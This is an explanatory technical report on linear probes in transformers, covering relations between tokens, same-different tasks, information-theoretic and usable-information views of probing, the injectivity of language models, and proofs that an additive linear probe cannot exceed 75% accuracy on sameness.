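# Linear Probes and Relations Between Tokens: What a Layer Has Computed and What a Probe Can Read

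## Tokens, relations, hidden states and probes

A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activations to find out what those activations encode. Training the probe leaves the network unchanged. Probes take little compute to train and work on almost any model, and over the past decade they have become a standard tool for studying networks that process language or images. A typical early probe tested for a property of one word, such as its part of speech. Relations between words, such as whether two words are the same or which noun an adjective modifies, are harder to probe. A layer can fully encode both words without encoding whether they match, and the probe's score alone often doesn't show whether the layer has computed the match.

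### How a transformer builds a hidden state

A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. In vision transformers, the tokens are square patches of an image. The token identity at a position is the vocabulary item or patch that appears there. The network first looks up an embedding for each token, which is a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Each layer then computes something from these vectors and adds the result to them.

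The hidden state of a position after a given layer is the vector at that position. It equals the embedding plus everything the layers so far have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, called this running total the residual stream and described components as "writing" to it. The term is still used and means adding a vector to a hidden state. Whatever one component writes stays there unless a later component cancels it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) starts from the same description.

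MLPs and attention heads update the hidden states. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron, also called a feed-forward block) multiplies the hidden state at one position by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers, multiplies by another matrix and adds the result back to the hidden state. A common nonlinear function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. An MLP can combine information already in one hidden state, but it has no access to other positions.

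In a GPT-type language model, an attention head at one position draws on the hidden states of that position and all earlier ones. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes this calculation using two matrices per head.

The query-key matrix, W_QK, determines which positions the head draws from. Let x be the hidden state at the current position and y the hidden state at a position it might draw on. For every available position, the head computes the score x^T W_QK y and scales it by a constant. A softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, called the attention pattern.

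The output-value matrix, W_OV, determines what the head copies. The head multiplies each source state y by W_OV, multiplies the result by the attention weight a(x, y), and adds the total to the current position:

x_new = x + Σ a(x, y) · W_OV y

Elhage and colleagues stress that these two parts are separable. Once the attention weight is fixed, a source's contribution depends only on the source. They imagine running a model that has attention heads but no MLPs, recording all the attention patterns, and then running it again with those patterns held constant. The output of the second run is a linear function of the tokens.

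An attention head can compare two tokens. Its score x^T W_QK y depends on both, and with a suitable W_QK it is high when x and y hold the same token and low when they don't. The resulting attention weight scales the copy of the source that the head adds to the hidden state, but the weight itself is not stored there. A probe on the hidden state can read only the scaled copy.

The other extreme is a transformer with no layers, which Elhage and colleagues use as a warm-up. It moves no information between positions, so it can only predict the next token from the present one, and the best it can do is approximate a table of which tokens tend to follow each token. Each hidden state holds the identity of its own token and nothing about any other.

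### What a linear probe does

A linear probe multiplies a hidden state h by a weight matrix W, adds a vector of constants b, and converts the resulting scores into class probabilities, giving softmax(Wh + b). With only two classes, this is equivalent to computing one weighted sum plus a constant and using the sign of the total to choose the class. A probe may also take several hidden states joined end to end, which matters when the property concerns more than one token.

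To train a probe, a researcher runs the network on labelled examples, records the hidden state at a chosen layer, and fits the probe's weights W and bias b so that it assigns high probability to the correct labels. The network's weights stay fixed. The fitting problem is convex, so any local minimum is also a global one, and a poor score is rarely caused by the optimiser. The researcher then scores the probe on held-out examples and repeats the process at other layers.

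*Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence* (2026) describes probes trained to classify sequences by which of two numerical rules had produced them. For each rule, 1,000 sequences were used to train the probe and 1,000 to test it, with one vector per sequence and the same split at every layer and all 16 token positions. The probe was not trained on the test sequences, but the transformer may have been trained on some of them, as is common. Held-out accuracy therefore shows that the probe generalises from one set of hidden states to another, which is weaker evidence than showing that the network computes the property on inputs that were not in its training data.

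Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers placed throughout a network without disturbing it. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into categories, their probes' error fell at almost every step, from 0.99 on the raw input to 0.31 after the last block. Even in an untrained digit-recognition network, the random early layers cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces similar work on language to Köhn and to Gupta and colleagues, who in 2015 trained classifiers on word embeddings to predict grammatical and semantic properties. Shi, Padhi and Knight did the same with the hidden states of a translation system in 2016, and several groups soon extended the approach to sentence embeddings.

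Linear probe performance in ResNet-50 improves steadily with depth, even though each layer computes its features from the layer below and so cannot contain more information about the input than that layer did. Alain and Bengio explained this by comparing a photograph of a lion with the same file printed as raw hexadecimal code. The code contains at least as much information as the photograph, but a person could not read it quickly enough to escape the lion. A linear probe therefore measures how accessible a piece of information is in a layer. The later concept of usable information quantifies this accessibility for any specified family of readouts.

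People use probes to check quickly whether part of a model contains, in Alain and Bengio's words, "any information about factor ____". *LPASS* (2025), which applies probes to models that detect security flaws in code, lists some later uses: studying hallucinations, locating the components that matter for a task, and reducing sycophancy (a model's habit of agreeing with its user).

### Two tokens, same or different

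A property of one token and a relation between tokens can require a layer to do quite different things. The simplest relation to study is sameness. *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (Tong and Pehlevan, 2025) defines a same-different task in which the input is a pair of vectors, each representing a symbol, and the label is 1 if the symbols are identical and 0 otherwise. Half the training pairs are "same" pairs. Training uses a limited set of symbols and testing uses newly drawn ones, so a network cannot pass by memorising its training pairs. Psychologists have tested honeybees, pigeons and crows on versions of the task, and they still disagree about whether the animals that pass have a notion of sameness or use a perceptual shortcut.

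A toy model makes it easier to see what a layer might contain. Suppose that the vocabulary has two tokens, A and B, that each sequence has two positions, and that all four sequences are equally common. We consider only the hidden state at the second position, which has five numbers. The first two record the token at that position, (1, 0) for A and (0, 1) for B. The next two can hold a copy of the first token, and the last can hold a "same" flag, which marks whether the two tokens match. The toy model omits the rescaling that real models apply to hidden states before each component uses them.

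| Sequence | Embedding only | After a head copies the first token | After an MLP adds a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| A A | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 0, 1) |
| B A | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 1, 0) |
| A B | (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 1, 0, 0) |
| B B | (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 1, 1) |

With the embedding only, A A and B A give exactly the same vector. No probe on this hidden state can separate them, however elaborate it is. (A probe that also receives the hidden state of the first position is in a better situation, since the two states together settle the answer.)

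Now suppose a head puts all its attention on the first position, and its W_OV copies the first two numbers of the source into the third and fourth places. All four vectors now differ, so the hidden state determines whether the tokens match. But none of its numbers represents "same", and no weighted sum of them classifies all four rows correctly.

Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, discuss the general form of such hidden states. A network can store an ordered pair of token vectors x and y as Ax + By, where A and B are different matrices that act as slots. Without the matrices, the sum loses the order, so a duck on a capybara gets the same representation as a capybara on a duck. In the toy, a plain sum would give (1, 1) for both A B and B A. The sum still shows whether the two tokens are the same, since that doesn't depend on order, but not whether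 B follows A. Wattenberg and Viégas also warn that the slots in a real network can overlap as directions in a shared space, instead of being separate coordinates as in the table.

Computing the flag takes one more step, which an MLP with two ReLU units can do. One unit adds the first and third numbers and subtracts 1. The other does the same with the second and fourth. For A A, the first unit gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 and the second gives 0, while for B A both give 0. The MLP adds the two units' outputs and writes the sum into the fifth place. A linear probe can then get every case right by putting a weight of 1 on the fifth number and subtracting one half.

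Something like this flag exists in trained networks. In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) trained vision transformers on images of simple objects in 16 shapes and 16 colours. In the harder of two tasks, each image held two pairs of objects, and the model had to determine whether both pairs stood in the same relation. This required classifying each pair as "same" or "different" before comparing the two results. In the early layers of a model pretrained with CLIP (a method that matches images to captions), attention stayed mostly within each object. Attention to the other object in the pair then increased, peaking at layer 5. A linear probe for whether a pair was "same" or "different" also reached its maximum accuracy at about layer 5.

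Adding the probe's "different" direction to the hidden states of a matching pair at layer 5 reliably made the model treat the pair as different, which is evidence that the model uses what the probe found. In deeper layers this mostly failed, although the probe scored just as well there. The result held for one other pretrained model, DINOv2, but not for the others tested.

*Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (2026) reports how much the attention and the MLP of the first layer each change probe accuracy on labels that a token's own content does not determine. In PatchTST, whose tokens are short stretches of a time series, attention added 5.7 points on a label for similarity between neighbours and the MLP added 12.5. This fits the toy example, where an attention head fetches information and an MLP compares it, though accuracy gains alone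 can't show that the components divide the work this way. In iTransformer, where each token is the whole series of one variable, attention added 2.2 points on the corresponding label and the MLP added 1.2.

### Relations in the input and facts from training

Interpretability papers also use "relation" for facts such as "Tokyo is the capital of Japan". A model learns these facts in training and stores them in its weights, and it can use one to complete a prompt that doesn't contain both terms.

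*Contrastive Projection* (2026) takes two prompts that differ in one respect, subtracts one hidden state from the other, and translates the difference into vocabulary items. With "The capital of Japan is" and "The currency of Japan is", the difference at "Japan" yields words about places on one side and words about money on the other. One token later, at "is", it yields capital cities on one side and names of currencies on the other. Tokyo ranks first among the capitals, although it appears in neither prompt.

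Probes and related linear methods do well on some of these facts. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists country and capital among the pairings for which several studies found a linear representation, while a study of pairings that seldom occur together in text, such as company and chief executive, found none. But this success shows little about comparing tokens, because the country alone determines the capital and a probe can get from "Japan" to "Tokyo" by lookup. Lookup doesn't work for telling whether two tokens are the same, since in a balanced dataset neither token alone gives any information about the answer.

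Some questions require both a stored fact and a comparison, such as "Does the second token name the capital of the first?" For probing, this question belongs with sameness because its answer also depends on both tokens.

### What did the layer contain?

For relations between tokens, a probe's score is unreliable evidence of what a layer encodes, whether the score is good or poor. Belinkov observes that researchers have often taken a good score as a sign that a layer encodes a property, and a poor one as a sign that the property is missing or unusable.

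A probe with one small hidden layer can score well on a same-different task even when the hidden states contain the two tokens but no comparison of them. Tong and Pehlevan construct by hand a network with four hidden units that solves this task from two raw symbol vectors. It sums the entries of each vector to get s and t, then computes |s + t| − ρ|s − t|, where ρ is a large positive number. For identical symbols, the second term is zero and the result is positive. For independently drawn symbols, the result is negative with probability (2/π) arctan ρ, which is about 94% when ρ is 10.

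*When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026) appears to report this problem in small transformers trained on addition. A probe with 64 hidden units detected a pattern that a linear probe on the same hidden states did not, and the pattern was gone by layer 3. The paper attributes this to the probe partly doing the addition itself.

A low score can be just as misleading. Lee and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Nanda and colleagues on a network trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes trained to distinguish black pieces from white ones reached only 62–75% accuracy. The same type of probe reached 99% when trained to distinguish the pieces of the player to move from the opponent's, because the hidden states encoded the board relative to that player.

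A same-different probe's accuracy, whether 95% or 52%, is likewise compatible with more than one column of the toy table. The person who trained the probe still needs to know which column their layer resembles.

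## Deciding whether information is absent, uncomputed or unreadable

A researcher whose same-different probe fails may conclude that the layer "does not encode" sameness. That phrase can mean that the information is absent, uncomputed or unreadable, and each case calls for a different response.

The information can be absent, as in the embedding-only column of the toy table. A bigger probe or more training data won't help.

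If the relation is uncomputed, the hidden state identifies both tokens but the network has not compared them, so a readout can succeed only by making the comparison itself.

The relation can also be unreadable, meaning that the network has compared the tokens and written the result, but in a form this probe can't use. A different probe may be able to read it.

Information theory gives an exact criterion for absence. It does less to separate an uncomputed relation from an unreadable one.

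### What no readout can recover

The entropy H(T) of a label T is the average number of bits needed to specify it. A same-different label with equal numbers of "same" and "different" pairs has an entropy of 1 bit. If R is a hidden state, the mutual information between label and state is

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

where H(T | R) is the uncertainty about the label that remains for someone who knows R and can use it perfectly. This is information in Shannon's sense. It takes no account of how hard the label is to work out from R.

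The data-processing inequality concerns what happens when a function c transforms R:

I(T; c(R)) ≤ I(T; R)

Computation on a hidden state can't add information about the label. In the first column of the toy table, the second position has 0 bits of information about sameness, so any head trained on it stays at chance on new balanced examples. The head's trained weights encode how labels depend on tokens in general, but not which token came first in a particular sequence.

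As already noted for ResNet-50, the information a whole layer has about the input can't increase with depth. The information at a single position can increase, because attention brings in content from other positions. When the toy head copies the first token to the second position, that position goes from 0 bits to 1 bit of information about whether the two tokens match, while the two positions together had 1 bit all along. In a GPT-type model, attention never draws on later positions, so if the data are balanced, the hidden state at the first of two tokens has no information at any layer about whether they match.

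### Why embeddings hold as much as the sentence

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) applied the inequality to BERT, a language model whose hidden state at each position draws on the words before and after it. They defined the goal of probing as estimating the mutual information between a linguistic label and these hidden states, also called contextual embeddings. Their theorem makes one assumption, that every contextual embedding is unique, so no two sentences or positions ever give the same vector.

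Under that assumption, the map from a sentence S to its sequence of embeddings BERT(S) is a bijection, so it has an inverse. Applying the inequality twice gives

I(T; S) ≥ I(T; BERT(S)) ≥ I(T; BERT⁻¹(BERT(S))) = I(T; S)

BERT's embeddings are a function of the sentence, so they contain no more information about syntax than the sentence does. The sentence is also a function of the embeddings, which means that no information about syntax is lost. The embeddings therefore contain exactly as much information about syntax as the raw sentence. This proof doesn't depend on BERT having learned anything, and it also applies to an untrained network with unique embeddings.

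Pimentel and colleagues went against common advice and recommended using the most accurate probe available, however large, because any probe's average log loss gives a lower bound on the mutual information and a better probe gives a tighter bound. They accepted the odd consequence that a perfect probe would reveal something about language but nothing about the representation. They thought "ease of extraction" was still worth studying but did not define it.

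Their own experiments show how far a real probe can be from a perfect one. In one task on relations between tokens, the probe received the embeddings of a word and of the word it depends on grammatically, and had to name the dependency. This label has 4.48 bits of entropy in English. About 0.45 bits of uncertainty remained with BERT embeddings, compared with 1.00 bits with fastText, a set of word vectors that ignore context. On part-of-speech labels, though, BERT did better than fastText in only five of eleven languages, and in Turkish it was 0.13 bits worse. The true mutual information can't be lower for BERT, because BERT's embedding determines the word and the word determines its fastText vector. So the probes had failed to learn from the available data something that the embeddings contained.

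### From a hidden state back to the prompt

The uniqueness assumption was plausible, since there are far more possible vectors than sentences, but Pimentel and colleagues did not prove it. In *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved a version for decoder-only (GPT-type) transformers. They showed that different prompts give different hidden states at the last token, with probability one over the random choice of initial weights.

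The theorem assumes a finite vocabulary, a limit on prompt length and at least one attention head per layer. The initial weights must come from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian. Training must consist of a finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. Every component must be real-analytic, which means that it equals its own power series around each point. Softmax and smooth activation functions such as GELU meet this condition, but ReLU does not because it has a corner at zero.

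The proof takes two different prompts and treats the squared distance between their last-token states as a function of the network's weights. This function is real-analytic because all the network's components are. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of zero volume, much as a polynomial is either zero everywhere or has finitely many roots. So if one choice of weights gives the two prompts different last-token states, almost every choice does.

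Such weights are easy to find. If the prompts differ in their last token or in length, we can switch off everything except the token and position embeddings. If they first differ at an earlier position, we can set an attention head so that the last position attends almost entirely to that earlier one. Random initial weights therefore have zero probability of being in the exceptional set for a given pair of prompts. Since there are only finitely many pairs, the probability of being in the exceptional set for any of them is also zero.

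Nikolaou and colleagues show that training doesn't move the weights into the exceptional set. A gradient step can stretch and bend the space of weights but, outside a set of zero volume, can't flatten it, so a region of possible weights that has volume before the step still has volume after it.

*Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (Von Strauss, 2025) extends the argument to each layer separately. At a given layer, either some pair of prompts collides whatever the weights are, or collisions occur only for a set of weights with zero volume. The embedding-only column of the toy table shows an unavoidable collision. One attention layer that can distinguish positions is enough to avoid this.

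The theorem doesn't cover models in which two vocabulary items have exactly the same embedding, because prompts that differ only in those items get the same representation. It also doesn't cover the image models that Lepori and colleagues trained to compare objects, since Nikolaou and colleagues leave vision transformers as an open problem.

#### Collision tests and recovery

Nikolaou and colleagues looked for collisions in six language models. They sampled 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text, a mixed text collection and Python code, and compared the last-token states of every pair, about 5 billion comparisons. No pair was closer than their threshold of one millionth. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between any two prompts' states was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.620 after the last.

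They then ran a harder test on GPT-2 Small and Gemma3-1B. For each of the ten prompts with the closest last-token states, they appended every token in the vocabulary and compared the resulting states, by their count more than 343 billion pairs per model. Again, no two states were identical. These tests still cover only a tiny fraction of possible prompts, so they support the theorem but can't replace it.

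They also built an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers the prompt from the hidden states of one layer, working from left to right. The state at the first position depends only on the first token, so SIPIT runs candidate tokens through the network until one reproduces the observed state. It then fixes that token and repeats the search at the next position. For a prompt of T tokens and a vocabulary of size |V|, this takes at most T × |V| trials. SIPIT uses gradients to choose which candidates to try first. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small's hidden states in a mean of 28 seconds per prompt, compared with about 3,890 seconds when candidates were tried in random order.

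*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) has since reproduced the recovery independently. Its own search method, applied to the last layer of GPT-2, recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly, and 97.5% with more optimisation steps and a wider list of candidates. Most failures involved common function words, whose embeddings lie close to many others, and the right token was usually near the top of the candidate list. In the paper's comparison, the released SIPIT code recovered all 100 test prompts.

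Unlike a linear probe, these algorithms have the network's weights and can rerun the network on any candidate, so their success shows that the information is present but gives little evidence of how accessible it is. They also need the hidden state at every position. The theorem implies that the last state alone identifies the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave to future work the problem of recovering the prompt efficiently from that state.

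### When rounding destroys the difference

The theorem treats hidden states as vectors of real numbers, but computers store them with limited precision, so two states that differ in theory can become identical after rounding.

Let m be the smallest distance between the hidden states of any two prompts in a set. Von Strauss shows that moving every state by less than m/2 cannot make two of them coincide. Rounding each of a state's d numbers to a grid with spacing δ moves the state by at most √d · δ/2, so any spacing below m/√d keeps the states distinct. With 4,096 numbers per state and m = 0.62, that means spacings below about 0.0097. Coarser rounding may also keep the states distinct, but this result doesn't guarantee it.

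Von Strauss tested this on Llama-3 and Qwen models with prompts drawn from 100,000 film reviews and web texts, and found no collisions at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits. Rounding activations to 4 bits produced a modest number of collisions, mostly in deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in models with 4-bit weights, but rounding the weights changes the function that the network computes and leaves the hidden states fine-grained.

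Long, repetitive inputs are the clearest case in which the final state can lose information. *Transformers need glasses!* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) compares a sequence with a copy that repeats its last token once more. It proves that the two final states become arbitrarily close as the sequence grows, provided that the influence of positional information fades with distance. In Gemma 7B, the difference between the final states of two strings of ones was near the limit of machine precision at a length of about 50. Varying the digits delayed the effect, and adding a comma after every third digit kept the states apart.

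This is compatible with the collision tests, which used ordinary text and code, but it means that a relation such as "this string has one more copy than that one" can be absent from a stored hidden state even though the real-valued theorem implies it should be there. The guarantee about training also does not cover weight updates with gradient clipping or low-precision arithmetic, as von Strauss notes.

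### Usable information

In ordinary text, once attention has reached both tokens, the last-token state almost always determines whether they match. The information is therefore rarely absent, and the state has the full 1 bit about sameness whether or not the network has compared the tokens. Even very weak attention is enough, because softmax weights are never zero and a faint trace of a token counts as much towards Shannon information as a strong one. If a probe receives both tokens' hidden states concatenated, the full bit is present from the embedding layer onwards.

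Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that "if probes or inversion methods fail, it is not because the information is missing". That seems right, apart from the exceptions above. But the same result is also a reason not to read much into their success, since a powerful enough readout could succeed at almost any layer. People who say that a layer never computed a relation can usually show only that a certain kind of readout can't use the relation there.

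Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, made this idea precise. They begin by choosing a family V of allowed predictors, for instance all linear probes. Each predictor f takes an input x and assigns a probability f[x](y) to every possible label y. The remaining uncertainty about the label Y, given the representation X, is the lowest average log loss that the family can approach:

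H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[x](y)]

They define H_V(Y | ∅) in the same way for predictors that receive no input and can only learn how common each label is. The usable information, or V-information, is the difference:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

The family V must allow a predictor to ignore its input, which a linear probe can do by setting its weights to zero. This keeps usable information from being negative. If V contains every possible predictor, the formula gives ordinary mutual information. For a classifier that can match the overall label frequencies, enlarging V never reduces usable information, which can rise no higher than the mutual information.

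Computation can increase usable information without adding Shannon information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message whose public key is known. With unlimited computing power, anyone could work out either the plain text or the encrypted text from the other, so both have the same Shannon information about any label. For a family of ordinary language-processing models, the encrypted text has almost no usable information, but decrypting it may produce a lot.

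The data-processing inequality fails here because its argument assumes the readout can do the processing itself, which a restricted family of readouts may be unable to do. The inequality still holds for any processing the family can do. For example, a weighted sum of weighted sums is still a weighted sum, so a purely linear step can't increase the linearly usable information in the vectors it starts from. Any increase has to come from a nonlinear step, such as an MLP's activation function or the softmax in an attention head.

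The choice of probe family is therefore part of the claim. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, point out that a highly nonlinear code can carry a lot of Shannon information about a label but little that a linear probe can use. They also argue that two representations can appear different when measured with a restricted family and the same when measured with a more expressive one. For example, the last two columns of the toy table differ for a linear probe but not for a small MLP.

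The amount of labelled data also matters. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, revised the 2020 analysis because that analysis assumed the probe has access to the true relation between representations and labels. They instead measure what a learner can extract after seeing a given number of labelled examples. By this measure, processing can increase the information a learner extracts, and a representation can even make its predictions worse, as BERT's high-dimensional embeddings did when labelled data were very scarce. As the number of examples grows, the measure approaches usable information for the learner's model family, or Shannon information if that family includes the true relation.

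### Two fair bits and their XOR

A two-bit example shows the full difference between Shannon information and usable information. Let a and b be independent fair coin flips, each 0 or 1, and let the label be a XOR b, which is 1 when they differ. This is the two-token same-different task with A written as 0, B as 1, and "different" as the positive label. The label has 1 bit of entropy.

Suppose first that the hidden state contains only b. The label is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever b is, so the state has 0 bits of information about the label. By the data-processing inequality, no readout of this state can do better than chance.

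Now suppose that the hidden state is (a, b). It determines the label, so it has 1 bit of Shannon information. A linear probe computes a score s = w₁a + w₂b + c and assigns the label 1 the probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The four inputs give these scores:

| a, b | a XOR b | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | c |
| 1, 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ + c |
| 0, 1 | 1 | w₂ + c |
| 1, 0 | 1 | w₁ + c |

The two scores for label 0 add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2c, and so do the two scores for label 1. Both labels therefore have the same average score, m. The log loss is convex in the score, so the average loss for each label is at least the loss at m. If every score were m, the probe would give every input the same probability, and its average loss would be at least 1 bit because the labels are balanced. Zero weights achieve exactly 1 bit. The probe therefore can do no better than ignore its input, so the linearly usable information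 is 0 bits.

A linear threshold can still reach 75% accuracy on the same state. The rule "predict 1 if a + b − 0.5 is positive" gets three inputs right and fails only on (1, 1). No linear threshold can get all four right, because the scores for the two inputs labeled 1 would then have a higher total than the scores for the two labeled 0, and a linear score always gives both pairs the same total.

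Accuracy depends only on which side of the threshold an input falls, while log loss also penalises confidence in a wrong answer. Using a + b − 0.5 as the probe's score gives an average loss of about 1.13 bits, which is worse than guessing. The result also depends on which readouts the family allows. A readout that applies the threshold first and then assigns a probability to each side extracts about 0.31 bits. That readout is not a linear probe in the sense used here, because it applies a nonlinear step before assigning probabilities.

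A score of 75% on this task is therefore not evidence that the layer has compared the bits. A probe fitted by log loss to perfectly balanced data would have zero weights. With a finite sample, slightly uneven counts can give it small nonzero weights, and its accuracy on balanced test data can then be 25%, 50% or 75%.

Finally, suppose that an MLP adds the product ab, which is 1 only when both bits are 1. One ReLU unit can compute it as ReLU(a + b − 1). The state (a, b, ab) still has 1 bit of Shannon information, since the new number is a function of the other two. But now

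a XOR b = a + b − 2ab

is a weighted sum of numbers in the state. A probe with the score k(2a + 2b − 4ab − 1) gives k for every input with label 1 and −k for every input with label 0. At k = 5 the average loss is already below 0.01 bits, and it approaches 0 as k grows. The linearly usable information is 1 bit.

| Hidden state | Shannon information about a XOR b | Linearly usable information | Best accuracy of a linear threshold |
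|---|---|---|---|
| (b) | 0 bits | 0 bits | 50% |
| (a, b) | 1 bit | 0 bits | 75% |
| (a, b, ab) | 1 bit | 1 bit | 100% |
| (a XOR b, b) | 1 bit | 1 bit | 100% |

The obstacle to a linear readout of two tokens exists for vocabularies of any size. This does not determine whether real language models already contain product terms for arbitrary pairs of features, which is an empirical question.

The last row of the table recodes (a, b) as (a XOR b, b). Wu (2026) uses this recoding in *Representational Acquisition Under Bounded Resources* to show that a recoding can keep all the information and still change how hard one part of it is to read. The comparison is now stored as a single number, but recovering a requires taking the XOR of the two stored numbers. A linear probe for a gets 0 bits from this state, although it got 1 bit from (a, b).

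The Othello network seems to have been a case of this kind. A piece is black if it belongs to the player to move and black is to move, or if it belongs to the opponent and white is to move, so its colour depends on two bits in the same way as sameness does. A hidden state that records whether the piece belongs to the player to move and which colour is to move has enough information to determine the piece's colour, but a linear probe trained on colour has trouble reading it.

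The example also shows why low usable information can't by itself distinguish an uncomputed relation from an unreadable one. One network might copy two bits into a hidden state as (a, b) and never compare them. Another might compute d = a XOR b and then write (d XOR b, b). Because d XOR b equals a, the two networks produce the same hidden state for every input. The second network is contrived because it undoes its own work, but it did compute the relation, and no probe of that state could show that it did. The evidence would have to come from other activations in the network or from what its earlier components could compute.

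## Why a linear readout cannot compare two tokens

A linear threshold used to tell whether two separate bits match gets at least one of the four possible inputs wrong. The same limit applies to every vocabulary and embedding, because a linear score on two tokens is always a sum of two terms, one for each token. The proof and the two accuracy ceilings below were derived for this report and are short enough to check by hand.

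### A score with one part per token

Let x be the first token and y the second, and let u(x) and v(y) be the vectors that represent them. The probe receives the two vectors joined end to end. Its weights then split into a part w₁ that multiplies u(x) and a part w₂ that multiplies v(y), so the score is

s(x, y) = w₁ · u(x) + w₂ · v(y) + c = f(x) + g(y)

where f(x) = w₁ · u(x) and g(y) includes the constant c. This is an additive score, which means that no term depends on both tokens together.

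Now take any two different tokens, A and B. They form two "same" pairs, AA and BB, and two "different" pairs, AB and BA. Each token appears once in first place and once in second place on both sides of this equation:

s(A, A) + s(B, B) = f(A) + g(A) + f(B) + g(B) = s(A, B) + s(B, A)

Suppose the probe outputs "same" when the score is above a threshold t. If it classified all four pairs correctly, the left-hand total would be above 2t and the right-hand total would be at most 2t. The totals are equal, so it must misclassify at least one pair. Converting the score into a probability doesn't help, because the probability rises with the score, so the same pairs stay above the threshold.

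The proof holds for u and v of any dimension, even if a deep network computes them, as long as the network processes each token separately. Adding a stack of MLPs at each position, with no attention between positions, therefore does not let a linear probe compare the two tokens.

The proof also covers some single hidden states. If a head has copied the first token into the second position and the resulting state has the form p(x) + q(y), then any weighted sum of the state's entries is also an additive score. The third column of the toy table and the slot form Ax + By are examples of such states.

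### The 75% ceiling

One error in four pairs gives an accuracy of 75%, which is also the limit for a vocabulary of any size V if the task is balanced. In a balanced task, half the examples are "same" pairs, with all V of them equally common, and half are "different" pairs, with all V(V − 1) ordered pairs equally common.

We can generate this mixture by choosing two different tokens at random and then choosing one of their four pairs at random. Each "same" pair comes up with probability 1/(2V) and each "different" pair with probability 1/(2V(V − 1)), as required. The probe gets at least one of the four pairs wrong whichever two tokens we choose, so its error rate is at least 25%.

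A probe can reach this ceiling by ranking the tokens. Give every token a different value f and use the score

s(x, y) = f(x) − f(y) + e

where e is positive and smaller than every gap between two values of f. The probe answers "same" when the score is positive. For a "same" pair the score is e, so the answer is right. For a "different" pair the score is positive if x has the higher value and negative if y does, so the probe gets exactly half of these pairs right. The overall accuracy is (100% + 50%)/2 = 75%.

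If both positions use the same embedding and no two tokens share a vector, almost any direction in the embedding space gives distinct values of f. This means that a linear probe can usually reach the ceiling in principle. With four tokens, f = 1, 2, 3, 4 and e = 0.5, the scores are as follows, with the first token in the rows and the second in the columns:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
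| **A** | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −2.5 |
| **B** | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| **C** | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| **D** | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The probe correctly scores the four "same" pairs on the diagonal as positive and the six pairs above it as negative, but it wrongly scores the six pairs below it as positive. With only A and B, it classifies three of the four pairs correctly and gets only BA wrong.

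This probe detects whether the first token ranks at least as high as the second, which is a relation between tokens but not sameness. Measuring accuracy separately on "same" and "different" pairs helps to show this. A probe reaches exactly 75% only if it makes exactly one error in every group of four pairs. Any two "same" pairs share a group, so a probe at this ceiling gets at least V − 1 of the V "same" pairs right. For a large vocabulary, it gets about half of the "different" pairs right.

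A linear probe also cannot score below 25% on this task. If one scored 20%, reversing all its answers would give another linear probe that scored 80%, which is above the 75% maximum.

#### What training finds

Researchers usually train probes to minimise log loss, which does not favour the ranking rule. In the balanced task, each token appears in first place equally often in "same" and "different" pairs, and likewise in second place, so an additive score has the same average over both labels. As in the two-bit case, the convexity of log loss then implies an average loss of at least 1 bit, with equality only when the score is zero on every pair. The linearly usable information about sameness is therefore 0 bits for every V.

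As with two bits, chance imbalances in a finite sample still give the probe small nonzero weights, so its accuracy on new balanced data can fall anywhere between the floor and the ceiling.

The ceiling on a linear probe's accuracy disappears when the data are unbalanced. If the vocabulary has V = 100 tokens and all V² ordered pairs are equally common, a probe that always answers "different" is right 99% of the time. In ordinary text, repeated tokens are often common words such as "the", so a probe can do well by checking for common words. Making half the labels "same" doesn't prevent this unless each token also appears equally often under both labels.

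### The lower ceiling for symmetric scores

Some readouts treat the two positions alike, for example by using the same weights for both. Their score is f(x) + f(y), which is the same whichever token comes first. They therefore cannot compute the ranking rule, which needs a plus sign for one position and a minus sign for the other.

Suppose again that the probe answers "same" when its score is above a threshold t. Call a token x high if f(x) is above t/2, and let k of the V tokens be high. The score of a "same" pair is 2f(x), so the probe gets the pair right exactly when x is high. Its accuracy on "same" pairs is therefore k/V.

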